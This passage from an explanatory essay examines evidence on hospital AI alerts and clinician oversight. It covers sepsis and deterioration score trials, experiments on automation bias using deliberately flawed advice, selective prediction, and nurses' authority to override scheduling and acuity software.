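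The index behind the RWJBarnabas programme did poorly when researchers compared it with other scores. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024), ran six scores on the records of 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. In 4.6% of the stays, the patient moved from a ward to intensive care or died on a ward. Here are three of the six:

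| Score | How well it separates patients (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Median warning at the high-risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| eCART, a machine-learning score | 0.895 | 11 hours |
| NEWS, the simple points score | 0.829 | 8 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 1 hour |

The median counts a missed case as zero hours of warning, so Epic's index gave at most an hour of warning in about half of the cases. At a comparable high-risk threshold, 14.5% of its positive scores were correct, compared with 23.3% for eCART. A team that responded to 100 positive scores would find about 15 deteriorating patients with Epic's index and 23 with eCART.

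Lowering the index's threshold to 41 increased the median warning time to 31 hours, but only 6.3% of positive scores were then correct, or about 15 false positives for each true one. Few response teams could keep responding to that many false positives.

These findings are consistent with the fall in deaths at RWJBarnabas. An hour's warning is enough if the team arrives within 15 minutes, and it helps more than an 11-hour warning that nobody reads. However, RWJBarnabas didn't compare Epic's index with another score, so its result doesn't show that the index was a good choice. It might have done better by sending the same team to patients flagged by eCART, or even by NEWS, which is free.

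### What a confirmed sepsis alert can prove

The first doubts about sepsis alerts were about their accuracy. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* traces the criticism of Epic's adult sepsis model to 2021, when outside researchers scored it at 0.63 on the scale used above. The article describes this score as flagging risk correctly 63% of the time, which is a different measure. Epic's model for children also did badly, catching 36% of the 189 sepsis cases in 166,943 emergency visits at eight New York sites. About 3% of its alerts were right.

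The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University and the company Bayesian Health, looked much better. Researchers followed it for two years at five hospitals and published the results in 2022. *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, Smith's article for the American Medical Association, reports that TREWS flagged 82% of 9,805 sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated nearly 90% of the roughly 32,000 alerts and confirmed 38% as sepsis. The researchers think that seeing which factors had triggered an alert helped clinicians trust it.

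The result that drew most attention compared antibiotic timing among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the software had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the median time to the first antibiotic order was nearly two hours shorter than when clinicians dismissed the alert, confirmed it later or never answered it. But a physician who already suspects sepsis will confirm the alert quickly and would order antibiotics quickly without it, so the alert may not have caused all of the difference.

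Suppose 200 patients with sepsis set off an alert that has no effect on their treatment.

| | Patients | Alert confirmed within three hours | Average time to antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician already suspects sepsis | 100 | 80 | 1 hour |
| Physician does not yet suspect it | 100 | 20 | 4 hours |

The 100 patients with confirmed alerts wait an average of 1.6 hours (80 wait one hour and 20 wait four). The other 100 wait an average of 3.4 hours, which is 1.8 hours longer, even though the alert had no effect.

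The TREWS researchers adjusted for patients' symptoms and severity of illness, which would remove some of this bias, but not all of it, because the record doesn't include what a physician suspected. Some patients whose alerts were dismissed probably had unusual symptoms that would have delayed treatment anyway. The effect of TREWS could be anything from almost nothing to most of the two hours, and a comparison based on clinicians' responses can't narrow that range.

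The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the system in May 2026. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) repeats Johns Hopkins' statement that the system has cut deaths by nearly 20% in dozens of hospitals. Suchi Saria, who leads the laboratory that developed it, argues that it is valuable because it catches sepsis before a clinician suspects it. Researchers would have to randomise who gets the alert to test that claim.

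### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

Studies without randomisation tend to favour sepsis alerts, though the randomised results are less encouraging. In northwest London, patients flagged by a digital alert had a 14% relative reduction in hospital mortality, according to ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert*. Kim and colleagues pooled 22 emergency department studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alert systems, as cited in Kshatri's *From AUC to Action* (2026). Because this average combines different alerts, recipients and responses, a hospital can't use it to identify which of them worked.

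The largest trial is SCREEN, which Arabi and colleagues published in 2025. It ran at five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021. The software looked for at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. It alerted the patient's own nurse and physician, and NEJM Journal Watch reports that both had to acknowledge the alert and document their response. All wards began with the alerts hidden, and groups of wards switched them on in random order. Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises trials, gives these results for 60,055 patients:

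| | Alerts shown | Alerts hidden | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | Risk 15% lower |
| Emergency call for cardiac arrest | 1.0% | 0.6% | Odds 24% higher |
| New dialysis or similar treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | Odds 20% higher |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | Odds 30% higher |
| New drug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | Odds 12% lower |

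The raw death rates were almost the same, so the whole benefit comes from statistical adjustment. Adjustment was justified because more wards had alerts later in the trial, when the pandemic had changed who was in hospital. Of the patients on wards with visible alerts, 11.8% had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of other patients. If the alerts saved lives among sicker patients, the raw rates could still be equal. But the conclusion depends on whether the model correctly separated the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic.

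The same caution applies to the apparent harms. More patients needed dialysis, perhaps because of COVID-19, because some lived long enough to need it, or because treatment damaged their kidneys. It would be inconsistent to accept the adjusted fall in deaths but dismiss the adjusted rise in dialysis.

A trial in children found no benefit. In *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department*, Scott and colleagues (2025) tested software that predicted septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously, at four paediatric emergency departments. Among 1,331 visits where clinicians were concerned about sepsis, 39.0% of children in the alert group received antibiotics and fluids within an hour, compared with 38.9% in the control group. The odds of progressing to shock were 1.12 times as high with the alert, but the confidence interval ran from 0.53 to 2.46, so the trial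 can't rule out a substantial benefit or harm.

The one-hour clock started when someone suspected sepsis, so if the alert had made clinicians suspect it half an hour sooner, children would have been treated sooner without any change in that measure. Fewer of them should then have gone into shock, but there was no sign of that either. Clinicians still found the software valuable and unobtrusive, and the departments were using it six months later, so users' approval is poor evidence that an alert helps patients.

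None of these trials shows whether an alert should go to the nurse or the prescriber. The SEPTIC trial at NewYork-Presbyterian's hospitals was designed to answer that by randomly assigning patients with signs of inflammation to no alert, a nurse alert, a prescriber alert or both. Researchers can then tell whether alerting the nurse adds anything once the prescriber knows. The main measure is the share of patients who have a lactate test, two blood cultures and a new intravenous antibiotic within three hours. According to the registry entry that Syfrah (2023) reproduces, the inpatient part enrolled 12,284 patients and finished in July 2024. Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* lists another 25,668 in the emergency part. The investigators published their protocol in August 2025 but do not appear to have published results by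 early October 2026.

### Fewer dismissals without clearly faster treatment

Clinicians dismiss many sepsis alerts. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, a survey of trainee physicians, found that many trainees considered the alerts disruptive and unhelpful. One response is to give the software more of the patient's record. The COMPOSER model predicts sepsis four to six hours before clinical signs appear. Its developers added a language model that reads clinicians' notes when the prediction is uncertain, and tested the combination, COMPOSER-LLM, at two emergency departments.

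*Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, reports that the share of alerts clinicians answered with "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but the difference was not statistically significant. Waiting times varied too widely to determine whether treatment became faster, became slower or did not change.

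Clinicians accepted a larger share of alerts after the change, but they also received more of them. The number of alerts rose from about 127 a month (2,539 in the 20 months before the change) to about 247 a month (1,978 in the eight months after it). If those counts are complete, dismissed alerts rose from about 35 a month to about 50.

A reply of "no infection suspected" also records an opinion, not a diagnosis, so a drop in such replies doesn't prove that the alerts became more accurate. The drop may be partly due to the software's use of clinical notes. A physician who suspects an infection often writes it down, and software that reads the note can then send an alert she agrees with because she already suspected the infection. The researchers could check this by counting how many accepted alerts came before the first mention of infection in the notes.

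### Why an alert may save no time

An alert can be correct but come too late. A 2024 University of Michigan study, summarised by TechTarget, found that Epic's adult model could flag some high-risk patients only after clinicians had recognised their sepsis. This is partly because a model can use blood cultures or other orders as signs of sepsis, and clinicians place those orders because they suspect it. Such a model can score well in tests but be of little use on the ward. SEPTIC's designers addressed this by leaving out patients already getting treatment, so a prescriber gets no alert if someone has ordered sepsis treatment, and a nurse gets none if the tests and treatment are already done.

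An alert can save at most the time until somebody would have noticed anyway. At 02:25, the nurse read the message about the woman who had had bowel surgery. If a physician had already planned to see her at 02:40, the alert could bring the decision forward by at most 15 minutes. It would not shorten the 70 minutes after her antibiotic order.

Two randomised studies in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, fit this pattern. At a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert shortened the median time from triage to antibiotics from 50 to 46 minutes. There was little delay left to remove, but the share of patients treated within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. In another hospital's emergency department, an early warning flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median by 42 minutes, from 3 hours to 2.3. Patients also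 spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (a median of 24.1 days, compared with 22.5).

The message to the pharmacist may have mattered as much as the flag, because it let the pharmacist start work on the antibiotic while the clinicians were still assessing the patient. The study tested the two together, so we can't separate their effects. A hospital that knows its antibiotic orders take an hour in the pharmacy could try the pharmacist message alone, which would be cheaper than a new prediction model.

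### The cost of needless treatment and visits

Sepsis alerts increase treatment for patients with and without sepsis. In SCREEN, 80.8% of patients who triggered a visible alert received new antibiotics during their ward stay, compared with 72.2% of those whose alert stayed hidden. Visible alerts also roughly doubled the share given intravenous fluids within 12 hours, from 6.8% to 14.4%. Fluids can help a patient in shock but harm one with heart failure. The rise in *C. difficile* infections amounts to about one more for every 660 patients admitted, a small risk for each patient that adds up to significant harm across a hospital.

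Even physicians are often wrong when they suspect sepsis. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a system that paged clinicians when a patient with suspected sepsis was about to miss the three-hour treatment target. More patients received the full set of treatments on time, but clinicians often stopped the antibiotics early and cultures were often negative. A hospital that measured only whether treatment was on time would have counted those patients as successes.

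Needless team visits take attention away from other patients. At Kaiser's rate of one new alert a day for every 35 patients, a hospital with 350 ward patients would get ten alerts a day. If each bedside assessment takes half an hour, they take up five hours of a nurse's day. A nurse with no other patients can manage that, but one borrowed from intensive care has to leave patients there. Escobar and colleagues looked for this harm in patients who never triggered an alert. Those patients' mortality did not rise, but they took very slightly longer to leave hospital. The researchers also note that many hospitals may be unable to afford remote nurses, whom Kaiser shares among 21 hospitals.

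As with the heart team, an alert can start the harmless steps while a clinician keeps a veto over the rest. A standing order for blood cultures fits this approach if the nurse is also allowed to depart from the sepsis protocol when it doesn't suit the patient. Antibiotics can wait for a bedside examination unless the patient is already in shock.

Suppose 100 patients set off a sepsis alert and 15 have sepsis. Treating all 100 immediately would give 85 people antibiotics they don't need. If a 15-minute examination correctly rules out sepsis in 57 of those 85, the 15 patients with sepsis wait a combined 225 minutes longer, or about four minutes for each unnecessary course avoided. The comparable figure for the cardiologist's check on the heart team was at least 135 minutes, because most of those activations were right. A veto before treatment causes much less delay for each unnecessary treatment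 avoided when most alerts are wrong, as long as the examination doesn't miss a patient who has sepsis. The hospital should therefore repeat the examination after an hour or two for anyone whose score stays high.

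## Automation bias and the failure to override

In most of the failures described so far, clinicians dismissed correct advice. Automation bias is the opposite problem, the tendency to follow software when it is wrong or to miss what it does not flag. For example, a bedside examination can spare a patient needless antibiotics only if the clinician is willing to disagree with the sepsis alert.

### Two kinds of error

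Researchers call the first a commission error and the second an omission error (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026, *Stuck on Suggestions*). The nurse in the UCSF overdose made a commission error when she trusted the barcode scan over her own doubts. A physician makes an omission error if she prescribes two interacting drugs because no alert appeared, when the alert had stopped working. Omission errors do not appear in alert logs, and most experiments have tested commission errors.

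Following software is not a bias in itself. Suppose a pharmacist accepts 95 of 100 recommendations and rejects the only five that are wrong. Her trust is justified. If she had instead rejected five correct ones, her acceptance rate would be the same, but she would have accepted all five wrong ones. Even that can be reasonable if nothing available to her would have exposed the errors.

A hospital can have both alert fatigue, which leads clinicians to ignore software, and automation bias, which leads them to trust it too much. UCSF probably had both at once. Reducing false alerts may make automation bias worse, because clinicians then have more reason to trust the remaining alerts, including the wrong ones.

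### The override as a safeguard

A common defence of imperfect software is that it is safe because a clinician can override it. That is true only if five things happen when the software is wrong:

1. The clinician notices the error.
2. She has information that doesn't come from the software.
3. She has time to check.
4. She has the authority to act on her doubts.
5. She acts before the patient is harmed.

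Clinicians correct an error only when all five requirements are met. If each is met 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones were met, all five are met 0.9⁵ of the time, or about 59%. If the software gave wrong advice for 20 patients, clinicians would correct about 12 of the errors and leave about 8 uncorrected. The override is still worth having, but a hospital can't assume its clinicians will catch most errors just because they are allowed to override the software.

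### Noticing that the advice is wrong

In experiments, clinicians often miss planted errors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category for how suspicious it looked, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

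| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without software, they were right 73.0% of the time. A normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points.

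These figures give a rough break-even point. If a share *q* of patients gets biased predictions, the average change in accuracy is

2.9 × (1 − *q*) − 11.3 × *q*,

which is zero when *q* is about 20%. The tool would therefore help on average if fewer than one patient in five got biased predictions. That is little comfort if the one in five always belongs to the same group, such as the very old.

The 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether AI training protects physicians from automation bias. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual sources. Half of them received the advice unaltered, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors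 in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% for physicians given unaltered advice and 73.3% for those given flawed advice in three cases, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If those three cases account for the whole difference, scores on them were about 28 points lower on average.

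So the training did not make these physicians immune to automation bias. But because the trial had no group working without ChatGPT, it can't show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. Part of the gap may be the benefit of good advice that the second group didn't get. In the 2023 study, accuracy with flawed advice fell below the unaided baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that found a similar drop. Correct advice in that simulation reportedly made a right decision ten times as probable, but this figure must refer to odds unless nearly everyone was wrong without help.

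All these experiments gave participants wrong advice far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and no real patient was at risk. These differences could bias the results in either direction. Frequent errors should make people suspicious, so rare errors on a ward might be harder to catch. But clinicians may check more carefully when a patient could die.

Evidence from real care is mixed. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, found no sign that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments into their notes. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the notes of physicians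 who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying of assessments, but the trial didn't plant errors, so it can't show how physicians would have responded to a wrong one.

### Information from outside the software

A clinician can't correct the software if everything she knows comes from it. The barcode scan at UCSF relied on the same wrong order, but the number of tablets in the nurse's hand was independent evidence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more when its advice is harder to check independently.

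Developers have tried to help by having software explain its predictions. In the 2023 study, Jabbour and colleagues gave half of the clinicians image-based explanations that showed what the model had relied on. With the biased model, these clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, compared with 11.3 without explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their accuracy fell even though the explanations revealed that the model relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

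The clinicians in that study had independent information (the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray) and an explanation that should have aroused suspicion, but many still followed the model. A hospital therefore can't assume that clinicians will use extra information just because it is on the screen. The study tested only one common type of explanation on one diagnostic task, and other types may work better.

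### Time pressure and long shifts

Checking software's suggestions takes time, so clinicians might rely on them more when rushed. Rosbach and colleagues tested this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images. The experts worked first without software, then at least two weeks later with software that suggested a percentage. In each round, half of the images had a time limit.

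Software made the estimates more accurate on average. But in 38 of the 560 pairs of estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without the software switched to a wrong estimate after seeing its bad advice. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), an earlier report of the experiment, counts only 29 changes from wrong to right. The average could still improve because many estimates moved closer to the truth without changing category. Some of the gain may also have come from practice, since the experts always did the round with software second.

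Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made them worse. The experts missed the true percentage by an average of 28 points with a time limit and 19 points without one, though this comparison involves only 38 reversals. Across all the images, Rosbach and colleagues found that experts relied on the software significantly more when time was short. More experienced experts, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied on it less.

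A busy clinician can also stop consulting the software. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week study of SHAKED, a tool built from several language models, in a large emergency department. The study covered 1,138 patients across one unit with the tool and a parallel unit without it. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

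The odds that a physician would open the tool fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a physician who used it for 68% of patients at the start of a shift would use it for about 29% five hours later. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but hours worked are only a rough measure of fatigue. The department may also have been busier late in the shift, or physicians may have learned which cases the tool helped with. The odds that they would use it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. The median or average stay was 4.9 hours in both units, so the tool's good advice did not noticeably speed up care.

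The two studies seem to conflict, probably because the pathologists saw the software's figure automatically, while the emergency physicians had to open the tool, and people short of time take whichever route requires less effort. If a hospital relies on tired physicians to open the software themselves, they will often not consult it, but if the hospital displays the software's opinion on their screens, they may accept it without checking.

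### Authority and the moment of harm

A clinician who spots an error may still need someone else to act on it. Her doubt is easier to drop if she has to phone a senior colleague than if she can pause the treatment herself.

Her correction also has to come in time. In the electrocardiogram study, wrong readings led to needless drugs for heart rhythm and clotting in 10% of cases. A cardiologist who corrects the reading the next morning can stop the blood thinner but can't undo a bleed that happened overnight. As with the heart team, a check protects the patient only if it finishes before the first irreversible step. If software acts within seconds, a clinician watching it can't stop it in time, even if policy gives her a veto.

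### Withholding doubtful predictions

If wrong advice misleads clinicians, the software could withhold its advice when it is likely to be wrong. Developers call this selective prediction. They usually test it by simulation, assuming that a clinician who gets no advice will decide as she would have without the software.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each treated nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, the first three without software. For the other six, software scored the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which are treated with antibiotics, diuretics and steroids respectively. Clinicians randomly saw either every score or a version that replaced the wrong scores with a message that the model "defers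 to you". They had to confirm that this message expressed no opinion about the patient.

The table covers only the decisions for which the software's score was wrong and a few for which the researchers withheld a correct score to imitate an imperfect filter.

| | No software | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |
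| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores removed almost all of the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. The remaining undertreatment looks like an omission error, even though the software displayed a message explicitly telling clinicians to decide for themselves. Some may have taken a missing score as a sign that the condition was absent. They may also have given more thought to the conditions that still had a score.

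A hospital that already shows clinicians every score would do better to withhold the wrong ones, since clinicians would give fewer unnecessary treatments and miss about the same number of needed ones. But a hospital without such software would miss more needed treatments in these cases than it does now if it adopted this approach. Jabbour and colleagues note that for respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

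There are two reasons for caution. The cases without software always came first, so tiredness or boredom could account for some of the later misses, though it wouldn't explain why overtreatment returned to normal. The filter also used the patients' known diagnoses. A filter in clinical use would have to rely on the software's own uncertainty, so it would miss errors the software made with high confidence.

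Prior experience with decision-support software may help. The share of missed treatments was only 2 percentage points higher with the software than without it among clinicians who had used such software in practice, compared with 13 points higher among those who hadn't. The study was too small to test this difference properly, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. A hospital could still try training staff to examine a case more closely when the software defers, and then check whether missed treatments fall.

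### Showing uncertainty, deciding first and dividing the cases

Another option is to show the advice with a warning about its reliability. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a preprint, reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, and serious errors had been planted in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating with a traffic-light colour. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families.

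Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is promising, but half of the recommendations were wrong, so the ratings had unusually many chances to help. If all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the physician gets a green light for wrong advice and may trust it more than she would without the colour. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it can't separate their effects.

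Clinicians could instead record their own opinion before seeing the software's. This forces them to look at the case unaided, and it lets the hospital measure how far the advice moves them. For a numerical estimate, the weight they give to advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees a suggestion of 80% and settles on 60%, they have moved 20 of the 40 points toward the suggestion, giving it a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues explain that a weight of about 0.5 is generally sensible when the advice is independent and offered in good faith. People typically give advice a weight of only about 0.3, though general practitioners assessing cancer risk gave software about 0.54 in one study. A weight near 0.5 is evidence of bias only if it stays that high when the advice is bad.

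The pathologists had recorded unaided estimates, but bad advice still led them to reverse some correct ones. They had made those estimates weeks earlier, so the experiment doesn't show whether writing down an opinion immediately before seeing the advice would protect them. Recording an opinion first might also make clinicians defend a poor one against good advice. It would suit a scan report or a difficult diagnosis better than a drug order, which already reflects the physician's opinion, so an extra box would only add to the interruptions.

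Clinicians would not be influenced by advice at all if the software handled the cases where it has proved reliable and they handled the rest without seeing a prediction. The Toronto proposal for ordering children's tests comes close, because a child whom the model doesn't select waits for a physician as usual. Keeping whole cases separate might also avoid the problem with withholding only part of the software's output. Jabbour and colleagues cite an experiment by Bondi and colleagues on a wildlife conservation task, in which participants saw either all of the software's output or none of it, and withholding it reduced the harm from wrong predictions.

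A clinician who never sees a case can't override the decision. The hospital would need evidence that the software is accurate on the cases it handles without a clinician, and someone would have to review a random sample of them. This arrangement suits a urine test that a nurse or parent can refuse much better than it suits a decision to send a patient home.

### When overriding makes accurate software worse

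All these designs assume that the clinician's own judgement is worth protecting, but sometimes the software is better. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 US physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. Access to the model hardly helped, even though the model alone outperformed the physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with the model had a median score of 76%, those without it had 74%, and the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

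Physicians may have overridden the model, or some may not have asked it the right questions. The cases were also tidy written summaries, so the model didn't have to examine anyone or decide which facts to collect. Still, physicians missed much of the benefit of a good answer when they made their decisions.

The triage study described earlier found a similar pattern in real care, where nurses who seldom agreed with the software did worse than the software alone. A trial at 16 Kenyan primary care clinics provides more direct evidence. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested nearly the same green, yellow and red tool that Penda Health had studied before. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 918 of them as safe and appropriate. Across all 1,000 alerts, clinicians followed the advice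 fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. Even if those included all 195 fully compliant responses, clinicians rejected some or all of the advice without good reason in at least 521 cases. The panel may have missed some reasons, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test.

It is less clear that patients suffered. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. There were too few failures for Agweyu and colleagues to detect a small benefit, let alone the effect of the unjustified responses.

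Physicians can also benefit a good deal from advice. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), nine primary care physicians responded to 200 written scenarios. With AI assistance, the share of their plans that followed guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, mainly because the physicians left out fewer steps. Nearly all the researchers work for Google, which makes the models, and another Google model graded the answers.

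Whether overrides help depends on how accurate the software is. For example, a clinician making yes-or-no decisions might correct 60% of the software's errors but also overturn 5% of its right answers.

| Software working alone, out of 1,000 | Errors she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Right answers after her overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 right | 180 | 35 | 845 |
| 950 right | 30 | 48 | 932 |

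The clinician is equally skilled in both rows. Her overrides prevent far more errors than they cause with the weaker software, but they make the results slightly worse with the stronger software, even though she still catches most of its mistakes. For a decision with two options, overriding improves accuracy only when the software is wrong in more than half of the cases she overrides.

The severity of errors matters as well as accuracy. In the second row, her overrides would still be worthwhile if each error she corrected would have done more than 1.6 times as much harm as each one she introduced. Preventing a few fatal doses can justify causing a larger number of harmless delays.

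Where software is demonstrably better than clinicians, telling clinicians in general terms to use their own judgement can hurt patients. The evidence that it is better has to come from the hospital's own patients and real outcomes. The written cases don't provide such evidence, and most sepsis scores would fail this test. If the software passes, a clinician should override it mainly when she has information it lacks, such as a test result that hasn't reached the record or a treatment the patient has refused. An alert could prompt her to enter that information and send it to whoever handles the case next.

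A clinician's unease may be valuable even when she can't explain it, since the CONCERN trial found lower mortality with software that picked up signs of concern in nurses' documentation. Such unease is a good reason for a second person to examine the patient promptly, but a weaker reason to cancel the software's recommendation before that examination.

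## Authority, liability and legal rules for overrides

A nurse who doubts the software's advice can ask for a second opinion, but this helps the patient only if she can hold the treatment in the meantime. She may be able to override the software on screen even though the hospital's rules forbid it, or she may expect trouble for an override the rules permit. At Vanderbilt, RaDonda Vaught overrode a medication cabinet. She said the hospital had told nurses to do so, but prosecutors still charged her.

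### A refused sepsis order

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a dispute at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's software flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse, who runs the unit during a shift, told nurse Adam Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her kidneys couldn't clear the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

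Hart's obstacle was a colleague's instruction, not anything on the screen, and an alert log would probably not record the argument. The account is largely his own, and we can't know what the fluids would have done. The hospital would not discuss the case, but a spokesperson said that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its care teams. That seems to permit overrides, but it doesn't specify whose judgement prevails when two members of the team disagree.

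### Schedules and scores that nurses can't change

Some software affects patients through staffing, and bedside nurses cannot override it themselves. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a US policy research centre, opens with a fictional nurse who spends a week looking for someone able to override the scheduling software. She is a composite of nurses' experiences.

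More than 130 hospitals in the HCA Healthcare chain use the scheduling software Timpani. El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that nurses in the AI Now study blamed it for six shifts in a row, ignored requests for days off and, in one case, a badly understaffed intensive care shift. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri, under the pseudonym Luke, said that nobody at his hospital could change the schedule, which was controlled by a team in Nashville that staff could reach only through the app. HCA replied that nurse leaders at its hospitals can change or override schedules when patient care requires it.

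Both accounts could be accurate if local leaders have a power that Luke's colleagues don't know about or that nobody uses. HCA also reports that nurses get 98% of their shift preferences, which would still leave 20,000 of every million unmet. The evidence against Timpani is thin, though. The study used focus groups with 16 nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60, all members of National Nurses United, a union that has campaigned against hospitals' use of AI. Wells and Park acknowledge that they can't tell how common such experiences are. HCA could answer the question about authority by publishing how often local leaders changed a schedule and how long each change took.

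Acuity scores, which estimate how much nursing a patient needs, raise a similar problem. In early 2024, National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 of its members. Half said their employer used software to work out acuity from the electronic record, and 69% of those said the scores didn't match their own assessments. A nurse quoted in the union's magazine complained that the score didn't count the teaching she gave patients during their stay, work that should have counted towards staffing. The survey doesn't show how often a score and a nurse disagreed, or which was right.

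Among nurses whose hospitals used scores to predict complications or readiness for discharge, 40% said they couldn't modify a score to reflect their own judgement. Hospitals have a good reason to prevent such changes, because they can't check a model's accuracy if staff overwrite its predictions. But a hospital can store the nurse's assessment beside the original score and use the assessment, rather than the score, to decide how many staff the patient gets.

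### Whether nurses feel safe overriding

TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* summarises an August 2026 poll of 202 nurses by Black Book Research, a consultancy. Only 38% said they felt safe overriding AI. The margin of error would be about seven points either way even if Black Book had picked the nurses at random, and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The other 62% may include some who were unsure.

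Other answers suggest why nurses might be wary. About 71% said the software could trace actions to an individual nurse, and 51% said their hospitals used data from AI in performance reviews or coaching. More than half had to write extra notes to explain exceptions. Nearly half used workarounds to reduce alerts, and a third were less willing to report a near miss. If that last figure is roughly right, monitoring overrides too closely could discourage nurses from filing the reports a hospital needs to find faulty alerts.

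### Why hospitals want protocols followed

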